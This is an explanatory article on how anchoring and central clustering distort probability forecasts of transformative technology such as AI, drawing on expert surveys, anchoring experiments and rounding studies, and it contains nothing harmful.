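# Anchoring and central clustering in probability forecasts of transformative technology

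## Subjective probabilities and how they are collected

Anchoring and central clustering are two ways in which a person's estimate of something uncertain can depend on something other than the evidence. Anchoring is the shift of an estimate toward a number the person encountered before or while making it. Central clustering occurs when estimates gather near the middle of the scale, or at a few familiar values such as 5% and 10%, more than the evidence warrants. Both affect everyday guesses about prices and arrival times, but they matter more in forecasts of transformative technology, such as the year in which machines will outperform people at every task, or the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. These forecasts rest mostly on judgment because there is no set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The answers may also be decades away, so a distortion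 caused by how the question was asked can go uncorrected for a long time.

In these cases, a forecaster reports a subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event. Two people with the same information can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. Researchers can learn the number only by asking for it. Elicitation is the procedure for asking for a probability or a date and recording the answer. It includes the wording and order of the questions and the form the answer must take.

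### Percentages, odds and log-odds

A probability can also be expressed as odds or log-odds. Odds are the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

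| Chance | Percentage | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

Going from 50% to 1% is a change of 49 percentage points, or 4.6 units of log-odds. Going from 1% to one in a million is a change of less than one percentage point but 9.2 units of log-odds, twice as much. Someone who answers in whole percentages has 49 steps for expressing the first change but can only choose between 1% and 0% for the second.

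Log-odds magnify differences between small probabilities, and they also track how evidence should move a belief. If an observation is twice as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, Bayes' rule says it should double the forecaster's odds. This adds 0.69 to the log-odds whatever the starting probability, moving a forecaster from 50% to 67%, or from 1% to about 2%. The second change is much smaller in percentage points, although the evidence is equally strong.

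For decisions, the plain probability is often a better guide than log-odds. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, and a one-in-100-million chance means 80. Each step down is at least 4.6 units of log-odds, but the first removes nearly all of the expected deaths.

### Why nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts

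Researchers usually check a set of probabilities for calibration. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, takes the definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen in the long run. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore also use proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters the best expected score for reporting exactly what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A person who believes the probability is q but reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which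 is smallest when p equals q.

Both tools need outcomes, and forecasts about 2050 or 2100 have none yet. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts of extinction. Both tools also need many outcomes, because a single event cannot show whether "10%" was a good number, and machines overtaking people at every task can happen only once. Very small probabilities are also hard to tell apart by their scores. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said one in a million gets practically zero, so even a long record would barely separate them.

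Lehmann shows that grading long-range forecasts before their deadlines can make them look too low, because an event can be counted as soon as it happens, but its absence can't be confirmed until the deadline. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published probabilities for earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. The Survey's probabilities look too low if judged only by the earthquakes that have occurred, but the forecasts for quiet areas run until 2038. Lehmann also simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events, and even these forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, only 35 of 2,018 settled questions had a deadline still in the future, yet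 including them raised the observed frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

Grading AI forecasts only by the milestones already reached makes the forecasts look too low. Suppose that in 2023 a group gave each of ten milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2040. If three are reached by 2026, only those three have a known outcome, and a naive count shows events happening 100% of the time against a forecast of 50%. Early arrivals are informative, but interpreting them requires knowing how much probability the group had placed on the first three years. Lehmann therefore recommends collecting a probability for each year instead of one total for the whole period.

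Short-range forecasts are easier to check. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts with horizons from hours to years, finds the market probabilities highly calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the researchers also found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. For AI, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined one-year forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth. There is little evidence on whether skill over one year carries over to thirty. For advanced AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed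 to check calibration.

### Telling the two pulls apart

Anchoring occurs when an external number, called the anchor, shifts a person's estimate toward it. For example, a shopper who sees a crossed-out price of $200 on a jacket might guess that it is worth $120. If the crossed-out price had been $90, the same shopper might have guessed $70.

Central clustering is the tendency to give probability estimates near the middle of the scale. For example, a person asked whether a pharmacy will still be open at seven, and then whether the last train will be late, might say "fifty-fifty" both times, even though no one has mentioned a number and what the person knows about pharmacies and trains is unlikely to support the same estimate for both. Clustering is harder to prove than anchoring because 50% is sometimes the right answer. An experimenter can show anchoring by changing the anchor and watching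 the estimates move, but to show clustering, the experimenter needs some independent idea of how widely the answers should have spread.

Different causes can produce the same cluster of answers. Many people may say 5% because it is a familiar small number, or because they recently saw it in a newspaper. In either case, some of them may be showing compression, which means reporting a probability closer to 50% than the belief or evidence behind it. Someone who believes the probability is one in 10,000 but writes 5% has compressed it by more than six units of log-odds.

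When forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, the main way left to test them is the split-sample test. Researchers divide a group at random, ask each half a different form of the same question, and compare the answers. Because the halves differ only by chance in knowledge or temperament, a gap too large to be chance must come from the form of the question. Asking everyone both forms would be a weaker test, since people who remember their first answer may make the second agree with it.

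Surveys of AI researchers include a large test of whether the framing of a question changes the forecast. Half of the respondents get a fixed-years framing, in which they give the probability that an event will happen by each of several given years. The rest get a fixed-probabilities framing, in which they give the year by which the event reaches each of several given probabilities. A person with a settled view would have a single curve of probability over time, and answers under either framing would be points on that curve. The two halves give different dates, so at least one framing draws out answers that do not come from a settled curve. The comparison does not show which framing does this, and both sets of dates may be wrong. Even if the halves had agreed, their dates could still have been inaccurate, because two wordings can share a bias.

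### Three bodies of forecasts

That framing experiment is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, responded. The October 2023 round added four publication venues and received 2,778 responses. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023, offered payment, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and heard back from 15%. With that response rate, the respondents may not represent the field. This is less of a problem for comparing framings, because people were randomly assigned to a framing after they had opened the survey.

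To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get the headline date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment, so a published date reflects the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' beliefs.

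AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its expert survey in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. A newer survey of AI researchers drew press coverage in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) leads with a policy finding, that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

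The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was smaller and much longer. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed their forecasts for four months, were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, and also predicted what the others would say. The organisers asked both short-run and long-run questions to see whether accuracy on the short-run questions was related to opinions on the long-run ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term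 questions had resolved.

In 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which it plans to run for three years with new questions roughly every month. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and a group from the general public. Not everyone answers each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which closed in May 2026. AI Impacts surveys a new set of respondents in each round, whereas LEAP returns to the same people and can track how individuals change their minds. However, a panelist's earlier answer may anchor the next one.

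"Transformative" means something different in each of the three projects. In the AI Impacts surveys, the central event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A parallel question concerns the full automation of labor, when the same is true of every occupation. Separate questions cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the answer refers to literal extinction. The tournament's long-run questions concern threats to humanity's existence, so the transformation they cover is a catastrophe. LEAP uses specific achievements, such as AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and written scenarios of how far AI will have advanced by 2030.

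The scenario question asked panelists what share of the panel would later pick the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the average answer as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ widely. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think the scenario has almost no chance of coming true.

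Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement about advanced AI to differing definitions, and their own summary contains an example. In it, they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption."

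## How a number seen first shifts an estimate

### The standard experiment

In the usual anchoring experiment, a participant first judges whether an unknown quantity is higher or lower than a given number, and then estimates the quantity. In this split-sample test, each randomly chosen group gets a different number.

The best-known experiment on this effect appears in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. Participants then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65, even though participants had seen the number come from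 a wheel and had no reason to think it was related to the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A common measure of the effect is the anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel study, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

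The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). To choose the anchors, they had one group of students estimate 15 quantities without any anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for other groups. Without an unanchored group, researchers can't tell which anchor shifted the estimates. In the wheel experiment, for example, people who had never seen the wheel might have said 25%, 45% or something in between.

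For small probabilities, the index depends heavily on the scale. If one group compares a risk with one in a million and another compares it with 10%, and their median estimates are 0.01% and 1%, the index in percentage points is 0.10, which looks weak. In log-odds it is 0.40, a little more than in the wheel study, because the second group's estimate is a hundred times the first's.

People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. The first four numbers give 24 in ascending order and 1,680 in descending order, so both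 groups started too low, and the ascending group started much lower.

### Five explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust toward a more believable value and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later added a stopping rule, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) set out in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person checks whether the anchor is plausible and, if it isn't, moves away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose someone would accept any figure from 25% to 45% for the share of United Nations members that are African countries. They would stop at 25% if they started from 10%, and at 45% if they started from 65%.

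Stopping early may also be a sensible way to save effort. *Pause before action* describes a model by Falk Lieder and colleagues in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate, and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more probable than the old one. Each step takes time. As a simplified example, suppose a person's knowledge supports an estimate of 30% and each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. Starting from 65%, the first step moves the estimate seven percentage points and the sixth only about two. Someone who stops after five steps says 41%, or 23% if they started from 10%. The index is then 0.33, and stopping was reasonable if moving another two points was not worth the time. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which the bias toward an outside starting point appears mainly when the process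 ends after a few steps.

According to the theory of selective accessibility, comparing a quantity with a number changes which facts come to mind. To judge whether African countries make up more than 65% of UN members, a person considers whether the share could be about 65%, and so thinks of how many countries Africa has. A person given 10% may instead think of how many countries there are elsewhere. Each person's estimate then draws on the facts they have just recalled.

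In scale distortion, by contrast, the person's idea of the quantity stays the same and only the meaning of the numbers changes. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) illustrates this with the height of the Eiffel Tower. After someone compares the height with 800 metres, lower figures seem small, so they need a higher figure to express the very tall tower they picture.

Participants may also take the anchor as a hint. If a shop assistant asks whether you think a jacket costs more than $200, you might reasonably assume that the price is near $200. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* that this should matter less when participants know the number is random. If the anchor does carry information, moving toward it can improve the estimate. A forecaster who has read a well-informed colleague's number should probably give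 it some weight.

Researchers can separate scale distortion from selective accessibility by presenting other numbers on the same scale between the comparison and the estimate. For example, a person could compare the Eiffel Tower with 800 metres, compare several other objects with other heights, and then estimate the tower's height. If the anchor had distorted the scale, the later numbers should override the distortion and the effect should disappear, whereas any facts about the tower that the anchor had brought to mind could still affect the estimate. Bahník found that anchoring survived, so scale distortion can't be the whole explanation.

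Selective accessibility has done poorly in other tests, however. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test meant to detect a signature of selective recall, and a fifth using a different method. None of the five gave evidence for it. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník asked people to name an example from the relevant category after the comparison, and the examples were not skewed toward the anchor. Some evidence does support the theory. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported weaker anchoring when the estimate alone would have brought the same facts to mind, as the theory predicts. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eye movements and concluded, in *Both Insufficient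 Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, that both processes operate.

Insufficient adjustment and economy of effort both predict that people in a hurry will stay closer to the anchor. Lieder's group found this when they penalized people for taking longer, though in a task quite unlike the standard experiment. Röseler and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of about half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. People with a time limit took about half as long as those without one, but the anchors did not affect them significantly more.

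The time limit may have been a weak test, because people who had one did not report feeling more hurried than people who didn't. Two of the other studies used unusual response formats in which anchoring largely disappeared, so there was little for time pressure to increase. The results are evidence against the simple claim that more time means less anchoring, but weaker evidence against adjustment in general.

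### How large the effect is, and what changes it

The largest review is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis published in *Management Science*. It combines 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, with a small correction for sample size. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group.

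This average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Schley and Weingarten describe the publication bias as extensive, but report that the effect remains large after they correct for it. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, said these corrections reduced the effect by a small amount. Studies of prices show a weaker effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. They found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported.

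The size of the anchoring effect also varies a lot between studies. In Schley and Weingarten's data, about 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies, and the rest is chance. Simonsohn (2015), in *"The" Effect Size Does Not Exist*, argues that an average over such different studies has no clear meaning. If anchors move estimates of river lengths more than estimates of door heights, the average rises whenever someone runs another river study. So forecasters can't use 0.825 as a constant to correct a particular forecast.

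Numbers that people see only in passing have little or no effect on their estimates. Some earlier researchers had claimed otherwise, for instance that an athlete's jersey number could shift estimates of the athlete's chance of success. Schley and Weingarten found weak or null effects for such incidental anchors. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reached the same conclusion, as did a 2020 meta-analysis by David Shanks and colleagues, which included new experiments. A page number on a questionnaire is therefore unlikely to shift a forecast much, but asking whether the chance is above or below 10% is much closer to the standard experiment.

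A meta-analysis cannot easily show why some studies find more anchoring than others. Studies with random anchors, for example, may also have used different topics or different participants. For *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, researchers therefore varied such features themselves in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. Its findings mostly agree with those of the meta-analysis, including a finding on knowledge that appears in the earlier version:

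| Condition | Anchoring in the meta-analysis | Anchoring in the metastudy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor is random or otherwise uninformative | Weaker | Weaker |
| Participants get help in resisting the bias | Weaker | Weaker |
| Participants know more about the topic | Weaker | Weaker |
| Participants earn money for accuracy | Weaker | Little or no difference |
| Anchor comes with information about direction | Weaker | Little or no difference |

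The weaker effect of uninformative anchors suggests that people partly treat an anchor as a hint. But the wheel study shows that a number can shift estimates even when people know it is random, so the hint explanation cannot account for the whole effect.

Debiasing helps, but a warning alone may not be enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, reported that forewarned people adjusted further from anchors they had generated themselves. One replication found evidence against this, and a later one also found no benefit. According to the review chapter *Anchoring effect*, people's estimates typically move toward the anchor even when people try to resist it. More demanding methods, such as listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong, help in a different way.

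The metastudy also found stronger anchoring under cognitive load, when participants had to attend to another task while they answered. This fits the idea that moving away from an anchor takes effort. The later replication of Epley and Gilovich's work did not find an effect of load, so the result on load is less secure than the others.

More extreme anchors also had larger effects in the metastudy. The psychologist Scott Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. These numbers shifted estimates as much as plausible ones did. Quattrone's group concluded that the shift grows with the distance of the anchor and then levels off. Beyond that point, moving the anchors further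 apart lowers the anchoring index even though people are no less affected. A gap of 20 points between estimates gives an index of 0.36 if the anchors are 55 points apart, but only 0.25 if they are 80 points apart.

The metastudy's results fit best with insufficient adjustment and a "noise" account, and less well with selective accessibility. In the noise account, an anchor has more influence when a person's own idea of the quantity is vague. The time-pressure studies are evidence against adjustment, however, so the mechanism is still unsettled. If the noise account is right, anchors should have an especially strong effect on questions such as the year machines will surpass people at every task, because few people have a precise answer in mind.

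### Anchors and probabilities

Most anchoring experiments use trivia that participants have rarely thought about. Plous (1989) tested whether the effect also appears for a subject that people care about and have already considered. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he asked more than 2,000 people for their best estimate of the percentage chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group first answered whether the chance was greater or less than 1%. Another first answered the same question about 90%, or 99% in one version. A third group saw no anchor.

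People who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than the unanchored group, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The pattern was much the same whether Plous asked about war occurring or not occurring, and it did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how worried they were about war. His chapter gives only the direction of the shifts, so their size cannot be compared with the index of 0.36 from the wheel study.

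Plous's surveys show that many people who had thought about nuclear war had not settled on a percentage, and that the question helped determine the percentage they gave. Like the framing experiment with AI researchers, the surveys cannot show which group was closest to the truth.

Plous suggests that survey writers can anchor respondents by accident. A national poll in 1984 asked Americans whether they would support a defence system able to shoot down 90% of Soviet missiles. Anyone who then estimated how well such a system would work had just seen a very high number. He thinks discussing a best or worst case can have the same effect, because people then consider an extreme value before they estimate the likely one.

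Tversky and Kahneman found that two ways of asking about the same uncertainty can also give different probabilities. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, a participant named either a value they thought the truth had a 10% chance of being below or a value they thought it had a 10% chance of being above. A second group saw the median values from the first and gave the odds that the truth was above each low value or below each high one. If the method made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, half as far from even odds on the log-odds scale.

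These quantities had known answers, so Tversky and Kahneman could check both groups. Outcomes that the first group had given a 10% chance occurred 24% of the time, so its answers were too extreme. Outcomes that the second group had given an average chance of 34% occurred 26% of the time, so its answers were too cautious. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people in the first group started from a best guess and did not move far enough from it, while people in the second started from the value in the question or from fifty-fifty odds. The experiment can't distinguish between those two starting points for the second group. The two methods closely resemble the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings in surveys of AI researchers, but nobody can yet check those answers in the same way.

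People can use one probability as the starting point for estimating another. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, although that bet has a 48% chance of success. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet has a 52% chance.

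Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little. If so, people will tend to be too optimistic about plans in which every step must succeed, and will underestimate the risk that a system with many parts will fail. The evidence for anchoring is less direct here than in the wheel study, because the bets differ in more than their starting numbers.

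### When people give a whole distribution

Forecasters often give several probabilities or dates, which together describe a distribution. Holm and colleagues tested whether an anchor shifts only the centre of a distribution or also changes its shape. They asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on one night in February 2023. Some estimated the average price, and others drew a histogram of prices across 16 ranges between $0 and $799. All could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

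Before answering, participants in the anchored groups said whether the average price was higher or lower than $134 or $546. These were the lowest and highest real prices, but participants did not know that. A control group drew the histogram without seeing an anchor.

| Result | $134 anchor | No anchor | $546 anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, estimated directly | $292 | – | $481 |
| Average price, calculated from the histogram | $339 | $363 | $418 |
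| Standard deviation of the histogram | $141 | $151 | $134 |
| Skewness of the histogram | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The anchors moved the direct estimates $189 apart but the histogram averages only about $80 apart. The anchoring index was 0.53 for direct estimates and 0.16 for histograms. Both anchors also made the histograms narrower. The high anchor moved the bulk of the histogram upward, which nearly removed its positive skew, meaning its longer tail of high prices. The low anchor did not change the skewness significantly.

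Holm and colleagues had expected a smaller effect on histograms, partly because a single number is more like a direct estimate than a drawing of many prices. The histogram might also have supplied its own anchor. Its scale ran from $0 to $799, and people who saw no other number put the average at $363, near the middle. The real average was $279.50. Because people tended to guess too high, the low anchor made their histograms more accurate, so an anchored estimate can be better than an unanchored one.

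The study gives some reason to ask forecasters for distributions, since the centre moved less, but it also suggests that an anchor could make those distributions too narrow. How well this carries over to AI is uncertain. The histogram described actual variation in hotel prices in Rome, whereas a forecaster's distribution for the arrival of a technology describes uncertainty about a single date. An anchor that makes people think hotel prices are more alike might not make them more confident about when a technology will arrive.

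### Whether some people are immune

Survey organisers could test forecasters and give more weight to those who best resist anchors, but this would work only if people who are easily moved by an anchor on one question are easily moved on others too. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) checked this with data from 41 studies and 9,825 people. They scored susceptibility in four ways, such as how far an estimate was from the anchor, and found that people's scores on different questions had an average correlation of only about 0.13.

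Averaging over more questions makes a score more reliable, but the typical study had six. With an average correlation of 0.13, the standard formula gives a six-question test a reliability of about 0.47, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A test would need about 16 questions to reach 0.7 if the correlation stayed the same.

Some of the studies produced consistent scores, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that those scores measured susceptibility. If every anchor in a test is too high, a person who gives high estimates about everything will look easily influenced. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, by Weber and Röseler, describes a smaller experiment designed to avoid such problems, in which 78 people were given high and low anchors. The anchors shifted the estimates, but all four susceptibility scores had very low or zero reliability.

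Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, obtained fairly reliable scores with a different procedure, which *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* explains. People first estimate a quantity without an anchor, then see an anchor and estimate it again. Their score is how far they moved toward the anchor, divided by the distance between the anchor and their first estimate. Someone who first says 100, sees an anchor of 150 and then says 120 has a score of 0.4. Teovanović found that these scores were only weakly related to intelligence, cognitive reflection and personality. Röseler and colleagues object that the first estimate acts as a second anchor. A person who hardly moves might be resisting the experimenter's number or might be anchored to their own first estimate.

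Low reliability may mean that people have no lasting differences in how strongly anchors affect them, or that they do and existing tests fail to detect them. Either way, a good score on such a test is poor evidence that a particular forecaster is immune to anchoring.

Experts as a group could still be less susceptible than other people. A researcher can test this by giving experts high or low anchors at random and comparing their average estimates, without measuring any individual's susceptibility. Plous describes such a study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, who let estate agents inspect a house in Tucson, Arizona, that had an official appraisal of $135,000. The agents received the same 10-page information packet, except that the listing price varied. On average, they valued the house at $114,204 when the listing price was $119,900 and at $128,754 when it was $149,900. A $30,000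 difference in listing price therefore changed the average valuation by $14,550, nearly half as much. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

A listing price is usually some evidence of a house's value, so some of this shift may have been reasonable. But the anchor still affected the agents even though they had seen the house, had plenty of other information and mostly had several years' experience. Greater knowledge of a topic was associated with weaker anchoring in the metastudy, though familiarity with nuclear issues made no clear difference in Plous's surveys. One possible reason is that knowing a lot about a subject does not always give someone a definite number. Experts on nuclear weapons have no set of past nuclear wars to base an estimate on, as estate agents do with recent house sales.

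AI researchers forecasting human extinction are in much the same position. Their expertise may help them judge what could go wrong, but not whether the probability is 1% or 10%. None of the data that Röseler and colleagues collected on susceptibility came from experts. A simple, direct test would be to ask half of a group of AI researchers whether the chance is above or below 1%, ask the other half whether it is above or below 50%, and then have everyone give an estimate.

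## Why estimates gather near fifty per cent and round numbers

Estimates also bunch together when nobody has mentioned a number. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that runs every two years, asks people for the percent chance of various events in their own lives and in the economy. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, sorted the answers from 2002 to 2014. One question asked for the chance that the United States would have an economic depression in the next ten years. The 50,661 responses divided as follows:

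| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 23.4% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 22.8% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 17.0% |
| 0 or 100 | 14.8% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.3% |
| Any other multiple of 5 | 5.5% |
| Any other whole number | 1.2% |
| No number given | 6.9% |

More people said exactly 50 than said 30, 40, 60 and 70 combined, and nearly everyone gave a multiple of five.

Estimates can gather near 50% and round numbers for at least four reasons. People may say 50% when they mean "I don't know", round their estimates, compress their beliefs toward the middle, or spread probability evenly over the possibilities that the question brings to mind. The reason matters for correcting the answers, because someone who rounded 52% to 50% has a belief close to the number they gave, but someone who meant "I don't know" may have no number to recover.

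### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

In conversation, "it's fifty-fifty" often means only that the speaker can't tell. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, suspected that some survey respondents use 50 the same way. Several surveys had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, and the answers showed a spike at 50 that made little sense as an estimate. The spike appeared when people could write any number, but it vanished in the paper's two new studies when respondents had a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that the open format leads some people to answer 50 when they have no idea.

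In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (2000), Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later described these people as writing down the phrase "fifty-fifty chance" without meaning a probability of 50 per cent.

Answers of 50 from people who have no idea can badly distort an average when the event is rare. Suppose 80 out of 100 people believe the chance is 2% and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The average is 11.6%, almost six times the estimate of everyone who has an opinion, although the median is still 2%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, proposed redistributing the excess 50s. That can repair the distribution of a group's answers, but an analyst can't use it to work out what any particular respondent believes.

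It is less clear how many of the 50s in the Health and Retirement Study mean "I don't know". About 5% of answers were 50 when the question was whether respondents would leave any inheritance, compared with about 34% when it was whether the stock market would rise in the next year. People usually know more about their own savings than about future share prices, so this difference fits the idea that 50 expresses ignorance. But 50% is also a more reasonable estimate for the stock market than for an inheritance. Respondents who didn't know could also have declined to give a number, as 6.9% of respondents did on the depression question.

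### Rounding

Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), found strong evidence that respondents to the Health and Retirement Study round their answers, some much more than others. They proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely they round, and then treating each answer as a range. If someone uses only 0, 50 and 100, an answer of 50 could stand for anything from 25% to 75%. If someone has also given answers like 35 and 85, their 50 probably stands for a much narrower range.

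Giustinelli and colleagues refined this method using an average of about 107 answers per person. About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and about 5% did the opposite. For example, someone who answers 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about their finances appears to round to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle. Rounding habits were fairly stable. The study sorted people into seven rounding categories, and from one survey to the next about 80% stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less.

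Even these finer answers are coarse for small probabilities. In the example, an answer of 30% covers 25% to 35%, or about 0.5 units of log-odds. An answer of 5% covers 2.5% to 7.5%, which is half as wide in percentage points but more than twice as wide in log-odds.

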